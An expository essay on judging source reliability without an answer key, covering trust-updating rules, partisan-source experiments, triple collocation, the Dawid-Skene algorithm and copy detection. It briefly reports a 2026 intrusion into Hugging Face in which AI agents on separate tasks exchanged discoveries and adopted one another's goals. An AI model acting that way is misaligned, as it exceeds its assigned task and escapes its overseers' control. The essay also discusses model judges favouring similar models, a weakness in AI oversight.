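The participants who valued agreement despite having feedback may have enjoyed being agreed with, and the experiments on flattering chatbots leave open the same possibility. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates people's wishes from their use of agreement as evidence. Thaler first asked people for their median belief about a quantity, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their median, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

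Someone who thinks both answers are equally likely shouldn't change her trust in the source after either message. But Thaler found that people's judgements leaned towards what their politics made them want to believe, on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Belief-based estimation can't produce this pattern, so some of the trust people place in sources they agree with probably comes from wanting the messages to be true.

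Feedback can overcome a preference for one's own side. In three experiments reported in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people repeatedly saw messages from supporters of their own party and the other party, and received outside feedback that showed which sources were reliable. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023) describe a task of this kind in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, in which Democrats and Republicans make an estimate on a neutral or political topic and revise it after hearing from another partisan.

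Participants in *Facts Over Partisanship* at first gave more weight to their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other party. With experience, this preference shrank or reversed, and they came to rely on the more reliable sources regardless of party. They learned in much the same way whether the topic was political or neutral, and whether or not they were paid for accuracy. The initial preference therefore looks more like an assumption about who is competent than a determination to defend their party. This is compatible with Thaler's result, since people may follow their wishes when the evidence is evenly balanced and still respond to clear evidence about a source.

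The clarity of the feedback also matters. *Facts Over Partisanship* found that people learned less well when a source's reliability was more uncertain. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, varied the feedback. Their participants played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide whether a green or a blue policy was better. On each round, they saw how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue. They then learned which policy was really better in one version of the task, but got only a noisy signal of it in the other.

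There were four kinds of station. Each expert endorsed the better policy 75% of the time at a helpful station, 50% at a random station, and 25% at an "opposite" station. At a slanted station, each expert endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. If three of five experts endorse blue at a helpful station, blue is 75% likely to be better. At a slanted station, the same result makes it only 19% likely, because more than three of the five would usually endorse blue if it were better.

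Participants began by assuming that stations were helpful, but they generally learned to tell them apart and adjusted their trust to match. With noisy feedback they still learned, but they struggled to notice slant. Each policy was better half the time, so 70% of the slanted station's endorsements went to blue, while the other three stations endorsed each colour equally often. Anyone who knew that the policies were equally good on average could have noticed this imbalance even without feedback. With real news, people rarely know how often each side should be favoured.

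The noisy signal was also more trustworthy than most people's own judgments. It depended only on which policy was better, so it was unrelated to the station's errors and had no political leaning. If people miss slant when they can check the station against such a signal, they will probably find it at least as hard to detect using their own opinions, which may lean the same way as the station.

### A language model rating another agent

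Language models also have to judge sources without access to the correct answers, for instance when several models discuss a question. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule for how agents in such a discussion might update their opinions and trust, then compares it with the behaviour of a real language model.

The rule describes the receiver's state with two numbers. The first, $h_w$, is positive if the receiver agrees with the message and larger if it holds its opinion more confidently. The second, $h_\mu$, is positive if it distrusts the sender. A standard function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns each number into a probability. The probability that the receiver gave to hearing this message is then

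$$Z = \Phi(h_w) + \Phi(h_\mu) - 2\,\Phi(h_w)\,\Phi(h_\mu).$$

This is the denominator of Olsson's rule in different notation, where $\Phi(h_w)$ is the receiver's belief in the message's claim and $\Phi(h_\mu)$ is one minus the receiver's trust in the sender.

Each message shifts the receiver's opinion and its trust in the sender in whichever direction would have made the message less surprising. As under Olsson's rule, agreement therefore increases trust, and a message from a distrusted sender moves the receiver's opinion away from what the message claims. When a trusted sender disagrees, the receiver mostly changes its opinion or its trust, whichever it was less sure of. This rule also keeps opinion and trust separate after each update, the same shortcut that trapped the juror after three correct denials.

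Caticha and colleagues tested the trust part of the rule on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at low reasoning effort. They chose twenty themes on which few people have strong feelings, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They asked the model for its opinion on each theme, then told it in a new prompt that it held this opinion either firmly or tentatively. The prompt also contained two to five earlier statements by another agent, some agreeing with the model and some not. The model rated the chance that the agent's judgement on the theme was sound, on a scale from 0 to 100, both with and without a further statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion.

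The researchers measured 712 changes in trust this way. The rule correctly predicted the sign of the change in 86.0% of cases, and the signed change had a correlation of 0.85 with the prediction. The model had no feedback about whether the other agent was right, and open questions like these may have no agreed answer, so agreement was almost the only evidence it had.

Half the new messages agreed with the model and half disagreed, so a crude rule that adds a fixed amount of trust for agreement and subtracts it for disagreement would get many of the signs right and might also correlate well with the ratings. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore strong evidence that agreement builds trust in this setting, but weaker evidence that the ratings follow the tested rule's finer predictions about how much trust should change. Calling an agent's judgement "sound" might also express only agreement with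 the agent, without any expectation that it will be right about anything else.

A second experiment measured changes of opinion. The model read six fictional records about a question, such as which of two canal locks opened first, and then an analyst's conclusion. The prompt stated how many of the analyst's last twenty answers had been right, from none to all twenty. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the five track records were worse than chance, so to score this well the model must usually have moved away from those analysts' conclusions. However, the model was given a record based on known outcomes, so it did not have to estimate the analyst's reliability from agreement.

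Caticha and colleagues then applied their rule to simulated populations of agents that were simple mathematical classifiers, not language models. Even with no built-in prejudice, populations of 400 split into two camps, each trusting its own members and distrusting the other camp. When the researchers labeled agents A or B arbitrarily and made some of them treat messages from their own label as more agreeable than they were, trust could divide along the labels. In some of these populations opinions also divided by label, while in others the two groups' opinions did not differ systematically.

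### Models as judges

A language model that grades answers without an answer key also judges a source by its own beliefs. It will probably mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions grades two models that are each right on 70%. If the first model's errors are independent of the judge's, the judge will mark 62% of its answers as correct. If the second model is wrong on every question that the judge gets wrong, plus some others, the judge will mark 90% of its answers as correct.

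In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of language models by how much their mistakes overlap, and found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. This extends earlier findings, which Caticha and colleagues cite, that model judges prefer their own answers to those of people or other models. Shared mistakes are one possible cause, but a judge may also prefer writing in a style like its own, which could raise a model's score even when the judge knows the right answer.

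Caticha and colleagues suggest that this self-preference might act like the labels in their simulation, with humans and AI agents as the two groups. They say the first step is to look for the predicted patterns in populations of language-model agents and in mixed groups of humans and AI.

### Trust in deployed systems

Ratings given inside a prompt are weak evidence of how a deployed agent would treat its sources. The trust experiment used one model at one setting, with a prompt that specified the model's belief and confidence and asked directly for a rating. A deployed agent may have no settled opinion, may be able to look up the answer, and may never explicitly rate its sources. The experiment also did not test whether a higher rating would make the model rely more on the other agent's next message. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people's ratings of a source can differ from its influence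 on them, so a test of deployed systems would have to measure what agents do with the messages they receive.

Such agents do influence one another. Caticha and colleagues cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents, working on separate tasks, exchanged discoveries and adopted one another's goals. But their description of the incident does not make clear whether the agents gave more weight to messages that agreed with what they already believed.

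The experiments on people don't test how well people learn to judge sources over months on a subject where they have firm beliefs and never find out the answer. Pescetelli and Yeung knew exactly how accurate their advisers were, but they asked participants about dots, on which nobody has a long-held opinion or a group to be loyal to. *Facts Over Partisanship* used subjects that people care about, but gave participants feedback. The virtual advisers also didn't learn to flatter anyone, as a real adviser might.

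Participants in the dot experiments also heard only one adviser on each question, so they could compare an adviser with themselves but not with other advisers. They could not have noticed that one adviser disagreed with everyone else or that two always made the same mistakes.

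## Estimating precision by comparing several sources

A person who hears from one adviser can measure only how often she and the adviser agree, and many combinations of their reliabilities would produce the same rate. If a second adviser answers the same questions, she can measure three rates: her agreement with each adviser, and the advisers' agreement with each other. There are also three unknown reliabilities, hers and the two advisers'. If all three people err independently, the rates determine the reliabilities almost completely.

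### Why a third source helps

Suppose three sources answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes". Source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is true. Let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let $m_{ij}$ be the agreement rate of sources $i$ and $j$, doubled, minus one. With independent errors,

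$$m_{12} = c_1c_2, \qquad m_{13} = c_1c_3, \qquad m_{23} = c_2c_3.$$

Two sources reveal only the product $c_1c_2$. With three, multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last cancels everything except source 1:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

Suppose that, without checking any answers, we find that sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $c_1^2 = 0.64$ and $c_1 = 0.8$, which makes source 1's reliability 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives $c_2 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.4$, so the reliabilities of sources 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.7.

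However, $c_1$ could also be −0.8. The reliabilities would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the agreement rates would be the same, because reversing every source's answers doesn't change how often they agree. Reversing only one source doesn't fit the data, since it would then disagree with each of the others more than half the time. The data therefore leave two possibilities, and we can choose between them if we know that one source does better than chance.

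Numerical reports work by addition instead of multiplication. Suppose the engineer installs a second remote sensor on the tank and compares it with the first sensor and her gauge. Let $V_{ij}$ be the variance of the difference between the readings of instruments $i$ and $j$. If their errors are independent, $V_{12}$ is the sum of the error variances of instruments 1 and 2. The difference between those two variances is $V_{13} - V_{23}$, because instrument 3 contributes equally to both terms. A sum and a difference determine both numbers, so

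$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{V_{12} + V_{13} - V_{23}}{2}.$$

Suppose the difference between the two sensors' readings has a variance of 3, the difference between the first sensor and the gauge has a variance of 5, and the difference between the second sensor and the gauge has a variance of 6. The first sensor's error variance is then $(3+5-6)/2 = 1$. The same formula gives 2 for the second sensor and 4 for the gauge.

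The third instrument also helps determine scale. With only two, the engineer couldn't tell whether both responded fully to temperature changes or one was perfect and the other responded only partly. Suppose the readings of all three have variances of 11, 12 and 14, and each pair has a covariance of 10. If the first sensor were perfect, the second sensor and the gauge would each have to register only 91% of every change, and their covariance with each other would be 9.1 instead of 10, so that explanation doesn't fit. She still couldn't tell if all three instruments registered only half of each change or read two degrees too high.

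### What the comparison assumes

The formulas require the sources' errors to be independent given the hidden state. The sources' reports should be related, since they describe the same thing, but one source's mistake must not make another's more likely. When sources share errors, the estimates can be badly wrong. Each source's reliability must also be stable across questions. If a source is excellent on half the questions and guesses on the rest, the estimate of its reliability will be wrong for both halves. Finally, there must be enough questions for the agreement rates to stabilize.

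Gentzkow and colleagues found that a person can't learn which sources to trust just by following more of them if the sources' errors may be related in any way. Their model relied on a trusted reading to solve this problem, while the three-source formulas assume that the errors are independent.

The engineer's own gauge can be one of the three sources, as in the tank example, so she no longer needs to know its precision before estimating the precision of the others. With the second sensor, she would have discovered that her gauge's variance is 4, not 1 as she had assumed.

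But she must write down her reading before she hears the others. If she moves hers halfway to the first sensor's, the formula gives that sensor a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, which makes it look twice as precise as it is. The formula also gives the second sensor a variance of 2.5 instead of 2.

### Clocks and winds

Physicists who build clocks face this problem because they have nothing better to compare the best clocks with. They call the formula for numerical reports the *three-cornered hat*, which *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (Vernotte and Lantz, 2018) traces to a 1974 paper by Gray and Allan. They usually apply it to the Allan variance, which is half the average squared change in a clock's frequency from one interval to the next. *KLTS* (2019) explains that the method works because comparing two independent clocks gives the sum of their Allan variances.

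Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, applied the formula to three copies of a cheap clock for astronomical instruments that corrects itself using satellite signals. They recorded the clocks for 200,000 seconds, about 56 hours, in each of five configurations. As their main result they chose a more cautious figure, the measured variance between two of the clocks, divided by two. This equals the average of the formula's estimates for those two clocks. The third clock affects only how the formula divides the total between them, and that division is the part that depends on the clocks' errors being independent. All three clocks received signals from satellites in the same patch of sky, and any error they shared equally would have cancelled out in every comparison.

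Sometimes the formula gives a negative variance, and Lau and colleagues leave gaps in their graphs where this happens. It can occur by chance when one clock is much better than the others. Vernotte and Lantz point out that the uncertainty about each clock depends strongly on the stability of all three. With normally distributed errors, the standard error of $\sigma_1^2$ after $n$ independent comparisons is

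$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{12}V_{13} + \sigma_1^4}{n}}.$$

After 100 comparisons, the engineer's estimates would be 1 ± 0.4 for the first sensor and 4 ± 0.7 for the gauge. The best instrument's variance has the largest relative uncertainty, because she can only estimate it by comparing the instrument with worse ones. If its true variance were 0.01 and the other two instruments each had a variance of 4, her estimate of its variance after 100 comparisons would be negative almost half the time.

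Geophysicists call their version *triple collocation* because it needs three measurements of the same place at the same time. It estimates each system's error variance and its scale relative to the others'. Stoffelen introduced the method in 1998 to assess a satellite's measurements of wind over the sea, using buoys and a weather model as the other two sources. Vogelzang and Stoffelen's *Triple collocation* (2012), a technical report for the European weather-satellite programme NWP SAF, describes this first use and lists later ones for wave height and sea surface temperature.

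In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that measures wind by tracking clouds and moisture in images from two satellites. They compared it with the operational satellite wind product of the US weather agency NOAA, using weather balloons as the third source. Balloons drift and measure only the air around them, although meteorologists often treat them as ground truth.

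The new method had a smaller estimated error than NOAA's on three infrared bands that follow water vapour: 3.31 metres per second against 3.76 (305 comparisons), 4.82 against 5.17 (225) and 4.77 against 5.28 (131). On a fourth band, which mostly follows the edges of clouds, NOAA's error was smaller, at 3.04 against 4.17 (454). The balloons' estimated errors were between 3.7 and 4.9. Vandal and colleagues think these estimates are too high, because both satellite products track the same features and the formula attributes any error they share to the balloon. A shared error lowers both satellite estimates equally, so it doesn't change which is smaller.

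They were testing their own method, and their samples were fairly small. In a rough calculation that treats the errors as normal and the comparisons as independent, the new method's lead on each of the three water-vapour bands is at most 1.5 standard errors. NOAA's lead on the fourth band, about five standard errors, is the only clear difference of the four.

### Diagnostic tests and Dawid and Skene's algorithm

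A medical test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it detects a disease that is present, and its *specificity* is the probability that it gives a negative result when the disease is absent. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), by Siu Hui and Stephen Walter, showed how to estimate both probabilities for two tests at once, even without a perfect test to compare them with.

A second population can take the place of a third test. Suppose doctors give the same two tests to everyone in a hospital clinic, where the disease is common, and to everyone in a village, where it is rare. In each place, they can measure how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is. That gives six measurements for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of people with the disease in each place. If the disease is more common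 in one place, the tests err independently, and their error rates are the same in both places, only two solutions fit the measurements. One is the other with the diseased and healthy groups swapped, so someone must still assume that a positive result makes the disease more likely. Three tests in a single population also work, with seven measurements for seven unknowns.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a more general method a year earlier. It handles any number of sources and answer categories, and it works even when some sources skip questions. Each source has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each answer for each possible true answer. The algorithm fills in these tables as follows.

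1. Guess the true answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each source gave each answer in each case. Also count how common each true answer is.
3. Use these rates in Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each answer is for each question.
4. Repeat the counts with these probabilities as fractions of an answer, then return to step 3. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

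The fractional counts are like an active-inference agent's soft counts, except that the agent scores each message only once, while this algorithm revisits every question in every round.

The table shows what happens with the three sources from the first example, if each has a single reliability for both answers.

| Round | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
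| After one round | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.724 |
| After two rounds | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| After three rounds | 0.881 | 0.814 | 0.706 |
| Final values | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The majority vote overestimates the precision of sources 2 and 3, because each source's own vote helps decide the majority. Source 1 disagrees with both of the others on 11% of the questions, and the majority vote counts it as wrong on all of them. In the next round, the algorithm compares source 1's log-odds of 2.09 with the others' combined 2.94 and estimates a 30% chance that source 1 is right on these questions. Later rounds raise this to the correct figure, 49%.

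The formula gives the same answer immediately in this simple case, but the algorithm is useful when the data are less tidy. Each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, or at least no less so, until no small change would help. Depending on the initial guess, the algorithm may still miss a better solution.

### Ranking many sources at once

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to get a better starting point. They score "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1 and calculate the covariance of every pair of sources. If errors are independent,

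$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the average of source $i$'s accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on the others. The number $b$ is the share of questions with the answer yes minus the share with the answer no.

In a grid of these covariances, each entry off the diagonal is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Finding the grid's leading eigenvector, a standard calculation in linear algebra, recovers those numbers up to a common factor, which is why Parisi and colleagues call the method *spectral*. With 100 sources, there are 4,950 pairs from which to estimate 100 numbers, so the noise in any single pair matters less. The method chooses the sign by assuming that most sources do better than chance.

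If $b$ is unknown, the method can still rank the sources but cannot determine how precise each one is. Suppose 90% of the true answers are yes. Then $1-b^2$ is 0.36, and someone who assumed an even split between yes and no would estimate every source's $2\pi - 1$ at 60% of its real value.

Parisi and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 simulated sources that answered 600 questions, with accuracies spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. The ranking placed the most accurate source first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in over 99%. They also tried 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. When they started the iterative algorithm from the spectral result instead of a majority vote, its median accuracy was at least as high on every dataset, including those where many programs made identical mistakes.

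Database researchers call this problem *truth discovery* when the sources are websites and the questions are facts. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general principle as a loop in which sources that often give true information get more weight, and information from sources with more weight counts as true. Some methods explicitly treat the weight as a precision, so that a source's figures scatter around the truth with a variance of one over its weight. These methods need some limit on the weights, because otherwise the program can take one source's figures as the truth, find no errors in them, and give that source infinite precision.

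Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three sources that list birthplaces for six politicians. Two sources list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, and one lists Hawaii. A majority vote returns Kenya, but truth discovery returns Hawaii because the source that lists it is more reliable.

Yet we can't tell from the six answers which source that is. The source that says Obama was born in Hawaii agrees with a second source on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, while the third gives different answers for all three. The third source agrees with the Hawaii source that Washington was born in Virginia, where the second says Maryland, and agrees with the second that Obama was born in Kenya. All three disagree about Gandhi. The pattern of agreement therefore doesn't distinguish between the two better sources. Trusting the Hawaii source on everything gives the right answers, but trusting the second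 puts Washington's birth in Maryland and Obama's in Kenya. Truth discovery can overrule a majority, but it would need answers about more politicians to determine when it should.

### Language-model judges and small samples

Developers who use language models to grade other models' work often average the scores of several judges. Dawid and Skene's algorithm can give the better judges more weight without having people check them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to judges' yes-or-no verdicts and chooses the sign that agrees with the majority. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models that classify code comments. Agreement rates between only two sources can't determine their reliabilities, but the study also used 400 answers from people to set the starting values.

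Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared the algorithm with his own simpler model. A confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 25 cells per judge. Ahn's model instead gives each judge five numbers. One measures how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and the other four are the quality levels at which the score rises by a point. Five judges rated news summaries, replies in conversations and translations. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, for the whole dataset and random samples of 50 items.

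| Material | Items | Plain average | Dawid and Skene | Ahn's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Replies | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Replies | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

With plenty of items, Dawid and Skene's algorithm clearly beats the plain average on summaries and replies. With only 50 items, it loses most of that advantage on summaries and does slightly worse than the plain average on translations. For the 50 summaries, 86% of the cells in its confusion matrices have fewer than five observations. Ahn's model keeps more of its advantage because it has less to estimate.

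The improvements are modest, but the weights that Ahn's model learned from agreement alone tended to be higher for judges that matched human ratings more closely. Across 14 judges, the rank correlations between the weights and how closely each judge matched human ratings were 0.65, 0.82 and 0.66 on the three kinds of material. Human ratings are also opinions, however, and Ahn's model has the same difficulty with shared errors as the other models. It also assumes that every judge's scores tend to rise with quality, which determines the sign.

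The number of questions an estimator needs depends on the sources. Parisi and colleagues show that the error in their ranking shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes four times as many. For the sources with reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three-source formula gives standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 after 600 questions. With an answer key, matching those standard errors would take about 87 questions for the best source and about 370 for the worst. As with clocks, judging by agreement is least efficient for the source that is better than its companions.

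Weak sources are much harder to assess. If two of the three are right only 60% of the time, their value of $m$ is 0.04, and chance alone moves $m$ by about 0.04 in a set of 600 questions. The formula for the third source divides by $m$, so its result would be almost meaningless. Reducing the noise to a fifth of $m$ would take about 15,600 questions.

### Witnesses who agree about a single case

A juror can't ask her witnesses hundreds of questions, but she may still find that their stories fit together. Philosophers have long debated whether this *coherence* is a reason to believe them. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make that story highly probable.

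In another version of the ten-person line-up, each person is equally likely to be the culprit. Two witnesses each have a one-in-three chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks someone at random. The juror can't learn anything about a witness's reliability from one identification alone. But if both witnesses independently pick the same person, each witness's chance of being reliable rises from 33% to 67%, and the person they picked is 80% likely to be the culprit. If they pick different people, each witness's chance falls to 25%.

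The agreement is informative because two guessers would rarely pick the same man. If two such witnesses instead agree on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, each one's chance of being reliable rises only to 40%, because guessers would agree half the time.

Agreement can support the witnesses' reliability only if the juror already gives them some chance of being reliable. If she is certain that both are guessing, she must put their agreement down to coincidence. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough agreement between independent reports could justify belief even if each report had no credibility of its own. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, by Bovens and Hartmann, cites later work that rejects this claim, and in its own model, reports from sources that answer at random leave confidence unchanged. The assumption about sign plays the same role in the three-source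 method, where agreement can show how reliable the sources are only if there is already a reason to think they lean towards the truth.

It would still be useful to say how much coherence a set of reports has, and to know that more of it makes the reports more credible. In the same paper, Bovens and Hartmann try to define such a measure. For two independent sources, the probability that both reports are true is

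$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2},$$

where $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the prior probabilities that none, exactly one or both of the reports are false. The number $x$ is the probability that a source reports something false divided by the probability that it reports it when it is true. It is 0 for a truth-teller and 1 for a randomiser.

Their example is a search for a body in Tokyo, on a map of 100 equally likely squares. One source says the body is in squares 41 to 60, and the other says 51 to 70. If $x$ is 0.25, the body is 52% likely to be in the ten squares where the reports overlap. If the sources had said 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, the overlap would be the same size, but the probability would be 62.5%. The second pair of reports fits together better whatever the value of $x$.

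To separate coherence from the other influences, Bovens and Hartmann divide the probability by what it would have been if the reports had overlapped completely. The ranking this gives can depend on $x$. Suppose the reports had been squares 26 to 60 and squares 41 to 75. They share a larger proportion of their squares than the original pair, but they are also vaguer. The new pair scores slightly higher than the original at $x = 0.25$ (0.82 to 0.81), but lower at $x = 0.8$ (0.94 to 0.95). Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some sets of reports can't be definitively ranked by coherence.

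Erik Olsson, who proposed the updating rule for trust, reached a stronger conclusion in his book *Against Coherence* (2005). His impossibility result is that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. The result covers measures that depend only on what the reports claim and how probable those claims are.

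The line-up shows why. Suppose two witnesses pick the same man out of ten, and two others give the same answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When each witness has a one-in-three chance of being reliable, the shared claim is 80% likely to be true in both cases. If that chance is one half, the claim is 93% likely to be true in the line-up and 90% likely for the yes-or-no question. If it is one fifth, the figures are 58% and 69%. A measure that ranks either agreement as more coherent will therefore favor the less probable claim for some witnesses, and you can't tell from the content of their reports which witnesses those are.

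Olsson's result does not undermine the three-source estimators, because they estimate reliability over many questions before inferring the answer to any one question. A juror has only a single case, so she must already know something about how reliable the witnesses are.

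## When sources share the same errors

The three-source formulas work only if the sources err independently. Suppose the engineer checks her tank with a gauge, which has an error variance of 1, and two identical remote sensors, which each have an error variance of 2. The sensors are side by side near a heating pipe, so both read too high when the pipe is hot and too low when it is cold. The pipe accounts for 1.5 of each sensor's error variance. Because it affects both sensors equally, the covariance of their errors is also 1.5. The other 0.5 is independent random error in each sensor.

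The difference between the gauge and either sensor has a variance of 3. When she subtracts one sensor's reading from the other's, the pipe's effect cancels, so that difference has a variance of only 1. The formula then gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{gauge}} = \frac{3+3-1}{2} = 2.5, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{sensor}} = \frac{3+1-3}{2} = 0.5.$$

Her best instrument now looks five times worse than the other two, because the formula takes the pipe's 1.5 away from each sensor and adds it to the gauge. In general, if $c_{ij}$ is the covariance between the errors of sources $i$ and $j$, the formula's answer with unlimited data is

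$$\hat\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_1^2 + c_{23} - c_{12} - c_{13}.$$

So a source looks less precise than it is when the other two share errors, and more precise when it shares errors with them. The table shows the results when the engineer combines the three readings in different ways.

| Weighting | Weight on the gauge | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| By the formula's estimates | 9% | 1.45 |
| Gauge alone | 100% | 1.00 |
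| Equal weights | 33% | 0.89 |
| Best possible weights | 64% | 0.64 |

A plain average would have served her better than the formula. Yet she calculates an error variance of 0.23, and collecting more readings won't change that. Adding more sensors near the pipe makes her more overconfident. The average of ten such sensors has an error variance of 1.55, but she would calculate 0.05.

### Errors that every source shares

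Suppose she moves the gauge next to the pipe too, which raises its error variance to 2.5. All three instruments now share the pipe's error, and the formula underestimates each variance by 1.5, giving 1 for the gauge and 0.5 for each sensor. These estimates rank the instruments correctly but make all three look much more precise than they are.

Comparing the instruments can't reveal a constant bias that they all share, however many the engineer has. If a technician calibrated all three against a standard that reads two degrees too high, every reading is two degrees too high, but the differences between readings are the same as they would have been with a correct standard.

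Yes-or-no reports have the same problem. Suppose three local websites report whether the council approved various proposals, and all three rely on one clerk. The clerk is right 70% of the time, and each website independently passes on his answer correctly 90% of the time. Any two websites agree on 82% of the proposals, so the three-source formula gives each a reliability of 0.9. Their true reliability is 0.66. When all three say that the council approved a proposal, a reader who started undecided will be 99.9% sure of it, but the chance that they are right is only 70%.

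The formula's figure of 0.9 correctly measures how faithfully each website repeats the clerk. Agreement between sources reflects whatever they have in common. This is the truth if they all observe it separately, but it could also be a clerk, a textbook or a popular prejudice.

### A test with four sources

With three sources, the formula usually finds an answer whether or not they err independently. A fourth source makes it possible to check, because there are now six agreement rates but only four reliabilities. As before, let $m_{ij}$ be the agreement rate of sources $i$ and $j$, doubled, minus one. If all four sources err independently, each $m_{ij}$ is the product of one number for source $i$ and one for source $j$, so

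$$m_{12}m_{34} = m_{13}m_{24} = m_{14}m_{23},$$

since each of these is the product of all four numbers. For numerical reports, the variances of the differences must satisfy the same pattern with sums instead of products.

Suppose four sources have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75. With independent errors, all three products are 0.096, and sources 3 and 4 agree on 60% of the questions. If these two share some errors and agree on 75%, $m_{34}$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The product containing $m_{34}$ becomes 0.24, while the other two remain 0.096. This gap would be roughly five standard errors, or slightly less, after 600 questions, but after 50 it could easily be due to chance.

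A violation shows that the model is wrong, but not which sources share errors. The product that stands out contains $m_{12}$ as well as $m_{34}$, so the same agreement rates would arise if sources 1 and 2 shared errors instead of sources 3 and 4. The two explanations lead to very different estimates.

| Explanation | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources 3 and 4 share errors | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
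| Sources 1 and 2 share errors | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A fifth source could show which pair shares errors, provided its own errors were independent of the rest. The estimator would repeat the test with sources 1, 2, 3 and 5. This group will pass if sources 3 and 4 share errors and fail if sources 1 and 2 do.

Sources that all share the same error can still pass the test. If a fourth website also relies on the clerk, all six values of $m$ are 0.64 and the three products are equal. The test checks whether a single common cause can explain all the agreement between sources, and the clerk is such a cause. Psychologists know this limitation well. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman used the same kind of pattern in test scores to argue that one factor, general intelligence, explained them all. The pattern was evidence of a common factor but could not show what that factor was.

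### Detecting copies

Copying is a common reason for shared errors, and database researchers have developed ways to detect it. The main principle, as Li and colleagues describe it, is that sources are unlikely to be independent if they make many of the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Suppose two websites each answer 100 questions with ten possible answers. Each website is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If the websites are independent, they will give the same right answer to about 64 questions and the same wrong answer to fewer than one. If one of them copies half of its answers from the other, they will share about 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Copying increases the shared right answers only slightly but multiplies the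 shared mistakes more than twentyfold. The contrast is weaker with yes-or-no questions because there is only one way to be wrong. Independent websites would share about 4 mistakes, and the copier would share about 12 with its source.

Because the true answers are never observed, a program must work out which of the shared answers are mistakes. Li and colleagues describe a method that adds a step to each round of the usual truth-discovery loop, estimating how likely each source is to have copied from each other source and adjusting the sources' weights to match. The method assumes that a copier also supplies some information of its own. Other methods use the history of updates to see which source tends to change first. Some also look for indirect copying, where several websites copy the same original or one copies another through a third. A more cautious approach sorts the sources into groups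 and combines information by group, so that a large group of copiers counts for less.

Shared errors fail to reveal copying when the copied source is accurate. A website that copies everything from a source that is right 99% of the time will share only about one mistake with it per 100 questions, so the copy looks like independent confirmation. This does little harm when the original is right, but it makes the original's rare mistakes harder to catch.

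Most truth-discovery methods start by giving every source equal weight, so they depend on the majority at first. If a false answer has many copies, the program may treat it as true and count the honest source's correct answer as an error. The majority is also a poor starting point when few sources give the true answer. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems.

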